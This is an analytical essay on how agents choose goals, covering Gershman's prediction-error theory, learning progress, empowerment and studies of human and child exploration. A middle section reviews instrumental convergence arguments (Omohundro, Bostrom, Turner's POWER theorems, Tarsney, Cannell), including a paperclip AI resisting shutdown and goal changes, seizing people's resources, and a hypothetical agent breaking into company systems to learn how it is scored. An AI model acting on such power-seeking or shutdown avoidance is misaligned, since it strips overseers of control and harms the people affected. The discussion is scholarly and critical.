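The record is one of the examples that Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses to argue for a third position in *Subjective functions* (2025). He suggests that the search for one objective behind all intelligence may be misguided, because an important part of human intelligence is the ability to make up new objectives. He accepts that natural selection may have produced every intelligent animal, but doesn't think this explains much about how intelligent behaviour works. He asks instead how an agent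 chooses its next objective.

### A task inside a choice of task

Gershman starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and removes the reward, leaving states, actions and rules that determine where each action leads. The agent then picks a state g as its goal and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in g and 0 otherwise.

An agent that sets its own goals has two problems to solve. The inner problem is to find the best policy for reaching the goal it has picked. The outer problem is to pick the goal, which requires a way to score goals against each other.

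The agent can't just pick the goal with the highest value, meaning the most discounted reward it could collect, because it could choose the state it is already in and collect a reward of 1 per step for doing nothing. Systems that learn their own reward have a similar problem, since they can give every output the maximum reward. Designers usually prevent this by tying the learned reward to an outside measure of performance, but Gershman wants the score to come from the agent.

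He calls a score of this kind a subjective function. It depends on features of the agent itself, whereas a reward for reaching the grain is the same for every rat. Two rats in the same place can therefore score the same goal differently if they have learned different things.

His candidate is expected prediction error. At each step the agent compares what it got, plus what it now expects, with what it expected a moment earlier:

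δₜ = R(sₜ) + γ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of a state's value for the current goal, and γ is the discount. A positive δ means that things are going better than the agent thought. The score U is the discounted sum of these errors that the agent can expect. Each later estimate enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first estimate is left:

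U = V − V̂

V is the true value of pursuing the goal from the current state. A goal scores well if V is higher than the agent's estimate, V̂. Staying put scores 0 once the agent knows the value of doing so. The derivation assumes that V̂ stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the agent adds up its errors.

### A lid and a rope

Suppose a rat can learn to lift a tin lid or climb a rope. Each task ends when the rat succeeds, so values lie between 0 and 1.

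| Goal | True value | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid, at first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rope | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lid, once learned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The rat starts with the lid. As it gets better at lifting the lid, its estimate rises to 0.8 and the score falls to 0, so it switches to the rope, although the rope is worth only half as much. A rat that chose by value would keep lifting the lid. An impossible goal scores 0 if the rat knows it is impossible, and less than 0 if the rat thinks it has any chance of success.

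Once the rat has mastered both the lid and the rope, each scores 0 and the rat has no reason to prefer either. Gershman therefore also offers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, the rope scores 0.24 and the lid 0.16, so the rat leaves the lid for the rope, then goes back to the lid once it has learned both. With α above one third, it never leaves the lid. Whether the rat keeps learning therefore depends on the value of α, which the theory doesn't specify.

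Once the agent has chosen a goal, subtracting a fixed estimate doesn't change which policy is best. Gershman says that someone who has reached the end of a maze has no interest in staying there to relive the victory. That boredom must therefore come from the agent updating its estimate and picking a new goal.

A bigger difficulty is that the rat doesn't know V. If 0.5 is its best guess of what the lid is worth, it should expect an error of 0, and the same is true for every other goal. To pick the lid, it needs another source of information, such as an estimate of how well it could do with practice or a memory of similar goals that went better than expected. Gershman acknowledges part of this problem. His formula uses the value of a goal under the best possible policy, and he notes that an agent may not know that policy when it chooses and would then need a substitute.

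### Lottery winners, pigeons and children at play

Gershman supports his proposal with several findings from psychology. One is hedonic adaptation, the tendency for people to get used to good things. Lottery winners are not generally happier than others, and a favourite food becomes less pleasant as people keep eating it. We would expect this if reaching a goal removed its appeal.

Homeostatic reward explains the food at least as well. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) notes that hunger comes back, which homeostatic reward also allows for. A rat that has eaten the same grain every night for a year has nothing left to learn about it. If expected prediction error were the only measure, the goal of eating the grain should score 0 permanently, but the rat wants it again the next evening.

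Gershman also cites a 2014 gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. But according to *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, the best-fitting model also included earnings and expectations. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) then separated the size of a reward from its probability. Happiness followed errors about the probability, which people could learn from, but not errors about the reward itself. This weakens the support for Gershman's particular formula, though it fits the broader idea that people enjoy learning. What makes people happy for a moment may also differ from what makes them choose a goal.

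People also prefer pay that rises over time, even when the total is lower. Gershman explains this by saying prediction errors roughly track how fast value is increasing. I don't think this follows from U = V − V̂, because the errors add up to the same total whatever happens along the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, wages of 3, 2 and 1 are worth 5.61 and wages of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 5.23, so a worker with the same starting estimate for both should prefer the falling wage.

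His account of information is more distinctive. An agent that overestimates its prospects has a negative score, because the truth will disappoint it, so it should put off finding out. (The paper once calls this score positive, but its formula makes it negative.) An agent that underestimates its prospects should want to know at once. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. In a 1974 experiment by Kendall, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that gave food every time, but only if coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming.

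Gershman supposes that the pigeons underestimate the value of the food because the delay after the light makes it hard to judge. In support, he notes that pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay is long. His guess is reasonable, but nobody has measured the pigeons' estimates independently. Without such a measurement, the theory can fit any result, because a theorist can call any animal that seeks information a pessimist and any that avoids it an optimist. The Huntington's result is better evidence because researchers measured optimism separately, although people may also avoid the test because they dread bad news.

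Children's play shows most clearly that people invent goals. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested 38 children aged four and five. In one task, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child walked straight to the box when an adult asked for help getting the stickers, but most followed the spiral when the adult suggested playing a game to get them. In another task, there were pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump for them. The children tended to take the low pencils when helping and jump for the high ones when playing.

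Gershman calls this conditional rationality, a term from earlier work. The goal is arbitrary, but once the children have chosen it they pursue it efficiently. The experiment supports his division into an inner and an outer problem, but it gives much less support to prediction error as the rule for the outer one, because nobody measured what the children expected from the spiral. Chu and Schulz note that children take on needless effort in play even when they already have the physical skills, and a game like that should score close to 0 on prediction error.

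### Learning progress

An older proposal covers much of the same ground. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an artificial agent for getting better at prediction, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed the idea for robots. In its simplest form, learning progress is

LP = average error a while ago − average error now

A robot watching television static makes large prediction errors that never shrink, so its progress is 0. Its progress is also 0 for a lamp it already predicts perfectly. If its errors about a toy have fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, its progress is 0.3, and it keeps playing with the toy. From 2007, researchers also applied the measure to how often an agent reaches a goal (its competence), making it a rule for choosing goals.

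Learning progress is much easier to compute than expected prediction error, because it measures improvement that has already happened rather than improvement still to come. The two also differ when an agent gets worse at something. Many systems use the absolute value of learning progress, so that the agent also practises skills that are declining. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi argue for this in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024). Gershman keeps the sign, because an agent that ignored it would pursue goals it expects to be disappointed by.

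Several experiments have tested learning progress directly:

- Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among activities of different difficulty. Both competence and learning progress influenced their choices.
- Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that adults stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there. Novelty also affected where they went next.
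- Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game.

Gershman cites this research as consistent with his theory, since people avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. But the research doesn't favour his formula over learning progress.

The most relevant experiment is a potion game by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. In each of 144 trials, the 175 participants chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, with no payment for a correct guess. Some potions had 12 possible recipes and others 24. Someone who has tried 9 of 12 recipes without success has made no measurable progress, but knows that only 3 are left. Molinaro and colleagues call this narrowing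 of the options latent learning progress, and it predicted people's choices better than the standard measure of learning progress.

This is closer to Gershman's idea, because it depends on what a person can infer about success that hasn't happened yet, but the researchers didn't include expected prediction error among their models. People also tended to repeat recipes they had already solved, which a pure version of Gershman's rule would not predict. They may have been practising so as not to forget, or they may have liked succeeding.

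### Goal-setting in working agents

Nobody seems to have built an agent that chooses its goals by expected prediction error. Gershman reports no simulation and writes that the proposal is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm. The most similar algorithm he names, Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias, uses expected errors to choose actions within a task, not the task itself.

Some agents set their own goals by other rules. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, describes many that estimate their learning progress in different regions of a space of goals and practise where it is highest. In *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025), an agent switches between whole tasks in this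 way, but also takes energy use into account.

*SUN* (2026) addresses when an agent should reconsider its goal, a question Gershman leaves open. An agent that keeps its goal until it succeeds may pursue something unreachable forever. An agent that chooses again at every step may switch goals so often that it moves almost at random. The SUN agent keeps its goal until its estimate of the goal's value drops below the estimate it had when it chose the goal. It therefore gives up a goal that is going badly, unlike Gershman's agent, which loses interest once a goal has gone well.

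Language models can propose goals in words. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), researchers prompted an agent to invent its own tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues gave the potion game to five models, with 50 runs each. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed the right potion more often than people did during the free-choice phase, but did worse on a surprise test of all the recipes. They tended to find one working recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much more like a person and scored almost perfectly on the test. Newer models may behave differently, but repeating one potion is what we would expect from an agent that chooses its goals by how surely it can achieve them. Subtracting V̂ is meant to prevent this.

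### One objective, one level up

Gershman's agent has many goals, but it chooses all of them by maximising U, so one could object that he has replaced one objective with another. He raises this objection himself and replies that a true subjective function differs from a higher-order objective because it depends on the agent's own features.

That difference is real but limited. If we add the agent's estimates to the description of its situation, the prediction error becomes an ordinary reward that depends on the enlarged situation. Other single objectives also depend on the agent. Empowerment depends on its body and sensors, and learning progress depends on what it has already learned. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes learning progress as the "single core objective of human and artificial agents", but it is a research agenda with no tested agent. *Agent-centric learning*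 (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) also describes two levels, the upper of which maximises empowerment over the agent's own store of knowledge.

Gershman's agent differs from a standard maximiser in one way. It picks the best goal now, with its estimates held fixed, and doesn't plan to maximise its lifetime total. If it did plan that way, it would have a reason to stay ignorant, because a rat that could hold its estimate for the lid at 0.5 would score 0.3 every time it lifted the lid.

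So the proposal is best seen as a single rule that produces many goals. Someone who believes in one objective can accept it, as long as that objective can refer to what the agent has learned. They would have to give up the idea that the agent's goal is a fixed state of the world, such as having food or holding power.

The rule also leaves room for drives. In Gershman's basic model, reaching any goal earns a reward of 1, whether the goal is eating or climbing a rope. A starving rat that knows all about grain would score eating at 0 and practise on the rope instead. Using α to mix in some value doesn't help, because V measures how well the rat can reach a goal, not how much it needs what is there. Gershman notes that the model could use richer rewards, but somebody would then have to specify that food matters more to a hungry rat, which is what a drive does.

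*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) proposes that people choose their own goals without relying on a single score. They judge a possible future with many partly independent mechanisms, including feelings, learned associations and social norms, and adopt it as a goal if it does well overall and seems within reach. The experiments on people fit this account fairly well, since competence, progress and novelty all influenced what they chose. But the researchers who ran the potion game modelled such influences as a weighted sum, so we can't tell from their data whether people combine them into one number or let them compete.

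## Whether almost every goal leads to seeking influence

Suppose one rat wants grain, another wants to raise a litter, and a third wants to climb every rope in the barn. All three might begin by learning the tunnels, staying healthy and driving off rivals. Someone who watched only this stage could predict much of their behaviour by assuming they want influence over their surroundings, although none of them does.

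If pursuing almost any goal means gaining influence first, a measure such as empowerment may describe intelligent behaviour well even when no agent seeks influence for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. A convergent instrumental goal helps with a wide range of final goals, and the dispute is over whether influence is one.

### From a list of tendencies to a proof

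Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He listed tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted", including improving themselves, protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, but unlike hunger or fear, they don't have to be built in, because they follow from having almost any goal.

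In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this list into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to avoid being destroyed and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it expects either event to result in fewer paperclips.

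Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed the part about resources mathematically. They divided an imaginary universe into regions and gave an agent a value for the state of each region. Even if the agent is indifferent to some regions, it can act there to obtain resources and use them in the regions it cares about.

The argument depends on the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that produces new resources and leaves the agent with everything it started with. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. An agent's plan may ignore a region where a cheap lunch is available, while leaving enough resources idle to start it. Adding the cheap lunch never makes such a plan worse, and makes it better if the new resources allow a more valuable action somewhere else. An agent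 that cares only about paperclips therefore has no reason to spare a region where people live. It will trade with them only while trading brings it more than taking what they have.

The model assumes that extra resources can only widen an agent's choices, but a real agent may have to guard its resources, or may make enemies by collecting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial.

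### POWER and a fork in the tunnel

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked a more general question: of all the rewards an agent could have, how many make it best to keep options open? They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s under R. E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The fraction at the front turns the total into a typical reward per step. Roughly, POWER is how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, if it didn't yet know its goal.

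Suppose a rat comes to a fork where the left branch leads to a single burrow and the right branch leads to a chamber with entrances to three more. Once the rat enters a burrow, it stays there forever. We draw each burrow's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the rat cares only about its long-run average reward.

Each of the four burrows is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. The passage on the left has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of one burrow. The chamber on the right has a POWER of 3/4, the average reward of the best of three burrows. The chamber's one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, compared with 0 for the passage, so both measures are higher on the right.

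We can reach the same figure without assuming any distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the burrows in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the left burrow in 6 of these and to one of the right-hand burrows in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most" goals. For each reward function, they consider every way of swapping rewards between states and check which choice is optimal more often. In more complicated worlds, their theorem guarantees only that the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as the smaller one.

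How far ahead the rat looks also matters. If it cares only about the next step, the three burrows make no difference. It compares the reward of the passage with that of the chamber, and each is equally likely to be higher.

When a ghost catches the player in the video game Pac-Man, the player enters a "game over" state and can go nowhere else, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions therefore favour staying alive over the long run, including those unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score. They also conclude that, for a machine with an off-switch, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

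### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The result about long-run averages also requires a symmetry. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into that copy, and neither set may overlap with the agent's remaining options. The fork meets this requirement because any one of the three burrows can stand in for the one on the left. Irregular randomness can break this symmetry. A second result holds for an agent with any degree of patience but requires a stricter symmetry.

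Even where these conditions hold, an action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. Suppose a rat can go straight to a hall with two burrows, or first to a lookout where it can either stay or continue to the same hall. The lookout offers three places to end up and has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the hall. But two times in three, the best of the three places is one of the burrows, and stopping at the lookout only delays the rat. Turner and colleagues use a case with these numbers to prove that their result is not a tautology.

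The way a modeller divides the world into states can also change the answer. Suppose the left burrow has five spots where the rat could settle, and we count each as a separate end state with its own independent reward. The right still has three end states, so going left is now optimal in five cases out of eight. Similarly, a machine that is off could count as one state, or as many states that differ in how the rest of the world looks.

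POWER can also overstate what an agent can do in practice. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. So they define a second version, which averages over the policies an agent would actually find. Under this version, a bounded agent can have more power in a place with a few obvious exits than in one with many hidden exits.

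A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts every assignment of rewards equally, although the rewards that come from designers and natural selection aren't random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad power-seeking. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sets out to extend the theory to them.

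Real incidents would not settle how common it is for goals to lead to seeking influence. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems to find out how it was being scored, it would be seeking access as a means to something else, the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom described. But we could not learn from a single case how many goals would produce that pattern.

### Why no single ranking of power will do

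Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a version of the argument that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His agents face decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each agent assigns a value to every outcome and maximises expected value. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing these values at random under three conditions: no outcome is favoured over another beforehand, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally.

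He defines a lottery as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" could mean several things, and the table shows how a random agent chooses under each definition.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More likely to take it than the other |
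| Room to improve on each of the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| As in the first row, but only after swapping the labels of some outcomes | At least as likely to take it |
| As in the second row, but only after swapping labels | More likely to take it than the other |

The first two rows cover several items on Omohundro's list. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so survival adds lotteries and removes none. Free information also adds lotteries without removing any, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. This argument for survival doesn't rely on counting states, so it avoids the problem with the five spots in the burrow.

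The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that such results are uninteresting if they follow from the meaning of "power". An ability can never be a disadvantage if an agent gives up nothing to have it. Tarsney replies that his results also apply to abilities that require a sacrifice. If one position is better in every direction, any agent with goals will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

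But real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because most actions close off some options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose a rat will end up in one of four burrows and can influence which one in two ways. It can rule out one burrow, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Or it can pick a favourite, giving that burrow a chance of 1/2 and each of the others a chance of 1/6.

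A rat that likes three of the burrows and hates the fourth should rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to get a burrow it likes. If it picked a favourite instead, it would have a 1/6 chance of ending up in the one it hates. A rat that likes only one burrow should pick that one, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting it, compared with 1/3 if it rules out one of the others. Which option more rats prefer therefore depends on how many burrows most of them like, and a measure of power that ignores their goals can't account for this.

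This is a problem for empowerment as a general description of behaviour, because it gives every position a number and so ranks them all. Here, empowerment is 0.42 bits for ruling out a burrow and 0.21 bits for picking a favourite. In a population of rats that are hard to please, it would predict the wrong choice nearly every time.

Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent that maximises expected value can do no better than that, so most such agents would give up a lot to get it. But in a world with many strong agents, seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet one. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. He concludes that the thesis has some truth but may have limited use for prediction.

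### Cannell's long-run argument

Jacob Cannell, who believes that a few general signals such as empowerment lie behind most human motives, makes a much stronger claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that for almost any values, planning far enough ahead amounts to planning for empowerment. He says selection favoured empowerment for this reason, since people reproduce some 30 years after birth and a brain cannot plan that far ahead.

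In a reply to a critic he puts the claim about planning roughly as follows:

best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ), as β approaches 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the agent values that state, and P is how much power the state gives the agent. The agent is more patient the closer the discount β is to 1. According to Cannell, the convergence theorems indicate that a suitable P exists for a wide class of values.

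The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't go that far. They concern which branch most goals favour and where patient agents tend to end up, and they allow agents that take the same first step to behave differently afterwards. The rat that turns right at the fork then enters a burrow, where its empowerment is zero for ever. A rat that valued only power would want to stay in the chamber. In this example, greater patience makes the two plans differ more, because the first rat's time in the chamber counts for less and less.

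Cannell could answer that the real world has few such traps and that a long-lived agent nearly always has more influence to gain. But an agent has to spend its influence at some point for it to serve any other goal. Suppose a rat's store of grain doubles every year, and the rat values a meal next year at 0.9 times a meal now. Each year of waiting then multiplies the value of the grain it eventually eats by 1.8. Whatever year the rat plans to eat in, it would do better to wait one more, but if it never eats, it gets nothing. In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner raised a practical version of this problem, that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them.

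*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and its comments contain three replies:

- Cannell accepts that taking a long view favours saving. He suggests using empowerment for the long-term part of what people want, and a model learned from people themselves for the short-term part. A designer could also adjust the discount to match a human one.
- He argues that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and an expensive submarine trip brings knowledge and a good story.
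- He expects people to become more patient as they live longer and get better at predicting the future, so the gap between short-term and long-term wants should shrink.

The first reply is sensible, but it gives up the claim that one objective is enough, as the "almost" in the title shows. The second is true of some spending, but it could justify nearly any purchase unless somebody measures the influence gained. Cannell grants that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception, and that the convergence fails for a person who wants to die. The third reply is a prediction about future people, so it can't explain why a rat, or a person now, gives up options for a meal.

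### A common route to opposite worlds

Even an agent with unlimited patience needs a goal to use its power for. Two agents with equal power, one that wants to cover the land with forest and one that wants to pave it, may build the same roads and collect the same machines for years. P gives both agents the same score throughout, and it gives no reason to prefer forest or paving when they finally use what they have.

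One of Cannell's critics compares changing goals to water running downhill. Some water collects in a pond near where the rain fell, but many rivers reach the same ocean, where no trace remains of where the water started. The critic fears that an agent trying to make people powerful would similarly erase their other aims, leaving them with nothing to use the power for. Another commenter points out that the values furthest from empowerment determine what kind of world we end up with.

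Cannell replies that an agent that wants you to have long-term power has no incentive to change your long-term goals, because you can use that power as you like. He reverses the picture of the river, arguing that futures branch, so agents that start from different places follow different paths. He adds that human values are complex and change over time, and that errors in modelling them build up. He therefore argues for planning for a wide range of possible future values, which he considers equivalent to planning for empowerment.

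That last reply is reasonable advice for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, and it is close to what POWER measures, since POWER is an average over many possible rewards. But averaging over the forest and the paving gives no basis for choosing between them. The reply about incentives preserves people's goals only because it takes those goals as given.

Cannell's account of selfish and altruistic machines supports the same distinction. He expects their plans to look very similar at first, which he calls bad news because it would be hard to tell them apart by what they say or do. If agents with opposite aims behave alike for a long time, seeing an agent gather influence is poor evidence about what it wants. An observer who knows that each burrow is equally likely to be the rat's goal starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and still has 1.58 bits after seeing the rat turn right at the fork.

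Seeking influence may describe very well how agents behave while they prepare to pursue their goals, and a long-lived agent in a world full of opportunities might spend most of its time preparing. A rat, by contrast, gets hungry every night and has to use some of its influence to eat. In both cases, the convergence of different goals on influence supports influence as a common means. But influence cannot be the source of the goals, because every version of the argument begins with an agent that already has one. This is why Tarsney has to set aside agents that value all outcomes equally, which have nothing to gain from power.

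## How people and animals explore

If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather influence, we learn little about its motives by watching it do so. A better test is to put people in a world with no set task and see what they look for. Researchers score each possible next action on several measures, such as how new it is or how much control it offers, and check which measure best predicts the person's choice.

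### Making things that make more things

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Players keep every element they make, and there are 720 to find. The game offers no outside reward, yet some people play for hours. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations. Gershman, one of the researchers, later argued that people make up their own objectives.

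The study compared two main motives. A player guided by uncertainty prefers elements they have seldom used. If the player has tried T combinations and used an element t times, the element's uncertainty value is √(log T / (t + 1)). A player guided by empowerment prefers to make elements that lead to many others. Combining life and clay scores 83 because it makes a human, which can lead to 83 other elements, including a ninja. Combining life and space scores 1 because it makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

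That count is only loosely related to channel capacity. Suppose a player owns every element and can combine the human with any of them. There are 84 possible outcomes, counting failure as one, so the capacity is log₂ 84, or 6.4 bits. For the alien it is 1 bit. The human scores 83 times as high as the alien by the count but only about six times as high by capacity. More importantly, capacity depends on what the player can do now. A player who has made a human but owns none of its useful partners has gained no control yet, although the human's count is still 83.

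Players don't know the rules in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and parts of the rules to estimate what a player might expect. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative. Empowerment (coefficient 0.38) predicted the choices better than uncertainty (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, while success in itself made them more likely to stop.

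The main weakness is that a failed combination can't be empowering, so a player who only wants to succeed will often look like one who wants empowerment. When the researchers compared successes only with successes and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but its coefficient was just 0.08. This check used the game's true rules, so the coefficient isn't strictly comparable with the one based on the networks' estimates. Another weakness is that players keep every element, so they never have to give anything up to get more options.

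Brändle and colleagues then had 97 people play a simpler version and 98 people play the same version with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. Empowerment predicted choices in the first group but had no positive effect in the second, where uncertainty was the better predictor. The researchers conclude that people use what they know about the world to guide exploration. That seems right, but the second group may still have wanted empowering elements and had no way to tell which ones they were.

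### Children and adults in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used a measure much closer to the original formula. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the game was about. Most of the exploration scores depended on how many achievements, such as making a tool, a player unlocked.

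They calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were. Information gain was higher for actions the player had seldom tried in a given situation. For empowerment, they used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate each situation's one-step channel capacity from what had happened to that player there, then added up the results.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. This may be because a player can score well on information gain by trying useless actions everywhere. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that it may be better to seek variety early on and control later. They did not train an artificial agent to maximise empowerment, but Ji and colleagues later did so in a version of the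 same game.

These correlations are weak evidence about motives. The empowerment score is a total over all situations, so it tends to grow as a player finds more places where actions have effects. The achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can make. A child who only wanted to build things, or to stay alive, would therefore tend to score well on both. Predicting individual choices, as Brändle and colleagues did, is a stronger test.

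Among the 10 children who talked to themselves enough for the recordings to be analysed, those who voiced goals more often, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such correlation. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that people explore by setting themselves goals at least as well as it fits the idea that they seek control.

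### Gopnik's proposal about causes

In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024), the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that learning about causes and gaining empowerment are two aspects of the same activity. Many philosophers now hold that X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it, because moving the needle won't make it rain. Empowerment also concerns whether changes in an agent's actions lead to changes in something else. An agent that looks for things it can control will therefore find causes, and learning about causes will let it control more.

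Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, develop the proposal in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). They hope it will explain how children can learn causes when there are far too many possible causal models to compare. A child could instead notice which actions reliably have effects, then combine these simple links into a larger model.

The usual empowerment formula doesn't quite capture this. For example, the rat's button works normally or in reverse, depending on a coin toss the rat hasn't seen. The rat's one-step empowerment, calculated from what it knows, is zero until it discovers the wiring and 1 bit afterwards. If the calculation uses the actual wiring instead, empowerment is 1 bit throughout, so learning doesn't increase it. Gopnik's proposal needs the first calculation, but *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes that artificial agents built to maximise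 control often assume a fixed model of the world. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that a formal link between the two traditions is still missing.

Some causal knowledge also gives little control. Yiu and colleagues say the moon causes the tides because moving the moon, if we could, would change them. This fits the definition of a cause, but a sailor studies the tides to know when to leave harbour and cannot change them.

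The best evidence for the proposal comes from infants. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a hanging mobile to babies' feet, and babies as young as three months kicked to make it move. John Watson found that infants smiled and cooed when a mobile responded to them but not when it moved independently. White's theory of competence predicts this. In these studies infants kept moving the mobile even when they stopped watching it, apart from a brief glance to check that it still worked. In a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, infants alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to watch but showed them what their kicks did.

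Toddlers also seem to learn causes through actions first. In a 2012 study by Meltzoff and colleagues, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. They then did the same. When the car moved by itself, they looked towards the light but didn't try to turn it on.

### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults with three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots and turned a star placed in a slot into another star. One machine always made a star of the same size, another made a large, medium or small star to match the slot, and the third made a star of random size. If the choice of slot is the only action counted, the matching machine has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the other two have none.

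When the researchers added a tiny slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults used the tiny slot on the matching machine. People also favoured that machine when they had to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, many could tell whether a machine gave them control over a star's size or its brightness while the other feature varied at random.

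This shows that children can recognise control and use it, but not that they want it for its own sake, because the researchers had told them what to make and the matching machine was the best tool for the job. The researchers asked about motives at the end of the first study, when participants chose a machine to keep. For making new things at work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the matching machine. For play, 31% of the children and 59% of the adults chose it, and the children's choices were spread about evenly across the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

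When children had no job to do, they showed no preference for control. The result is hard to interpret, because each child answered only one question about play. The children had also already seen nine stars from each machine, so they may have had nothing left to learn from the matching one. If children seek gains in empowerment, that could explain why they didn't prefer it, though the random machine offered no further gain either.

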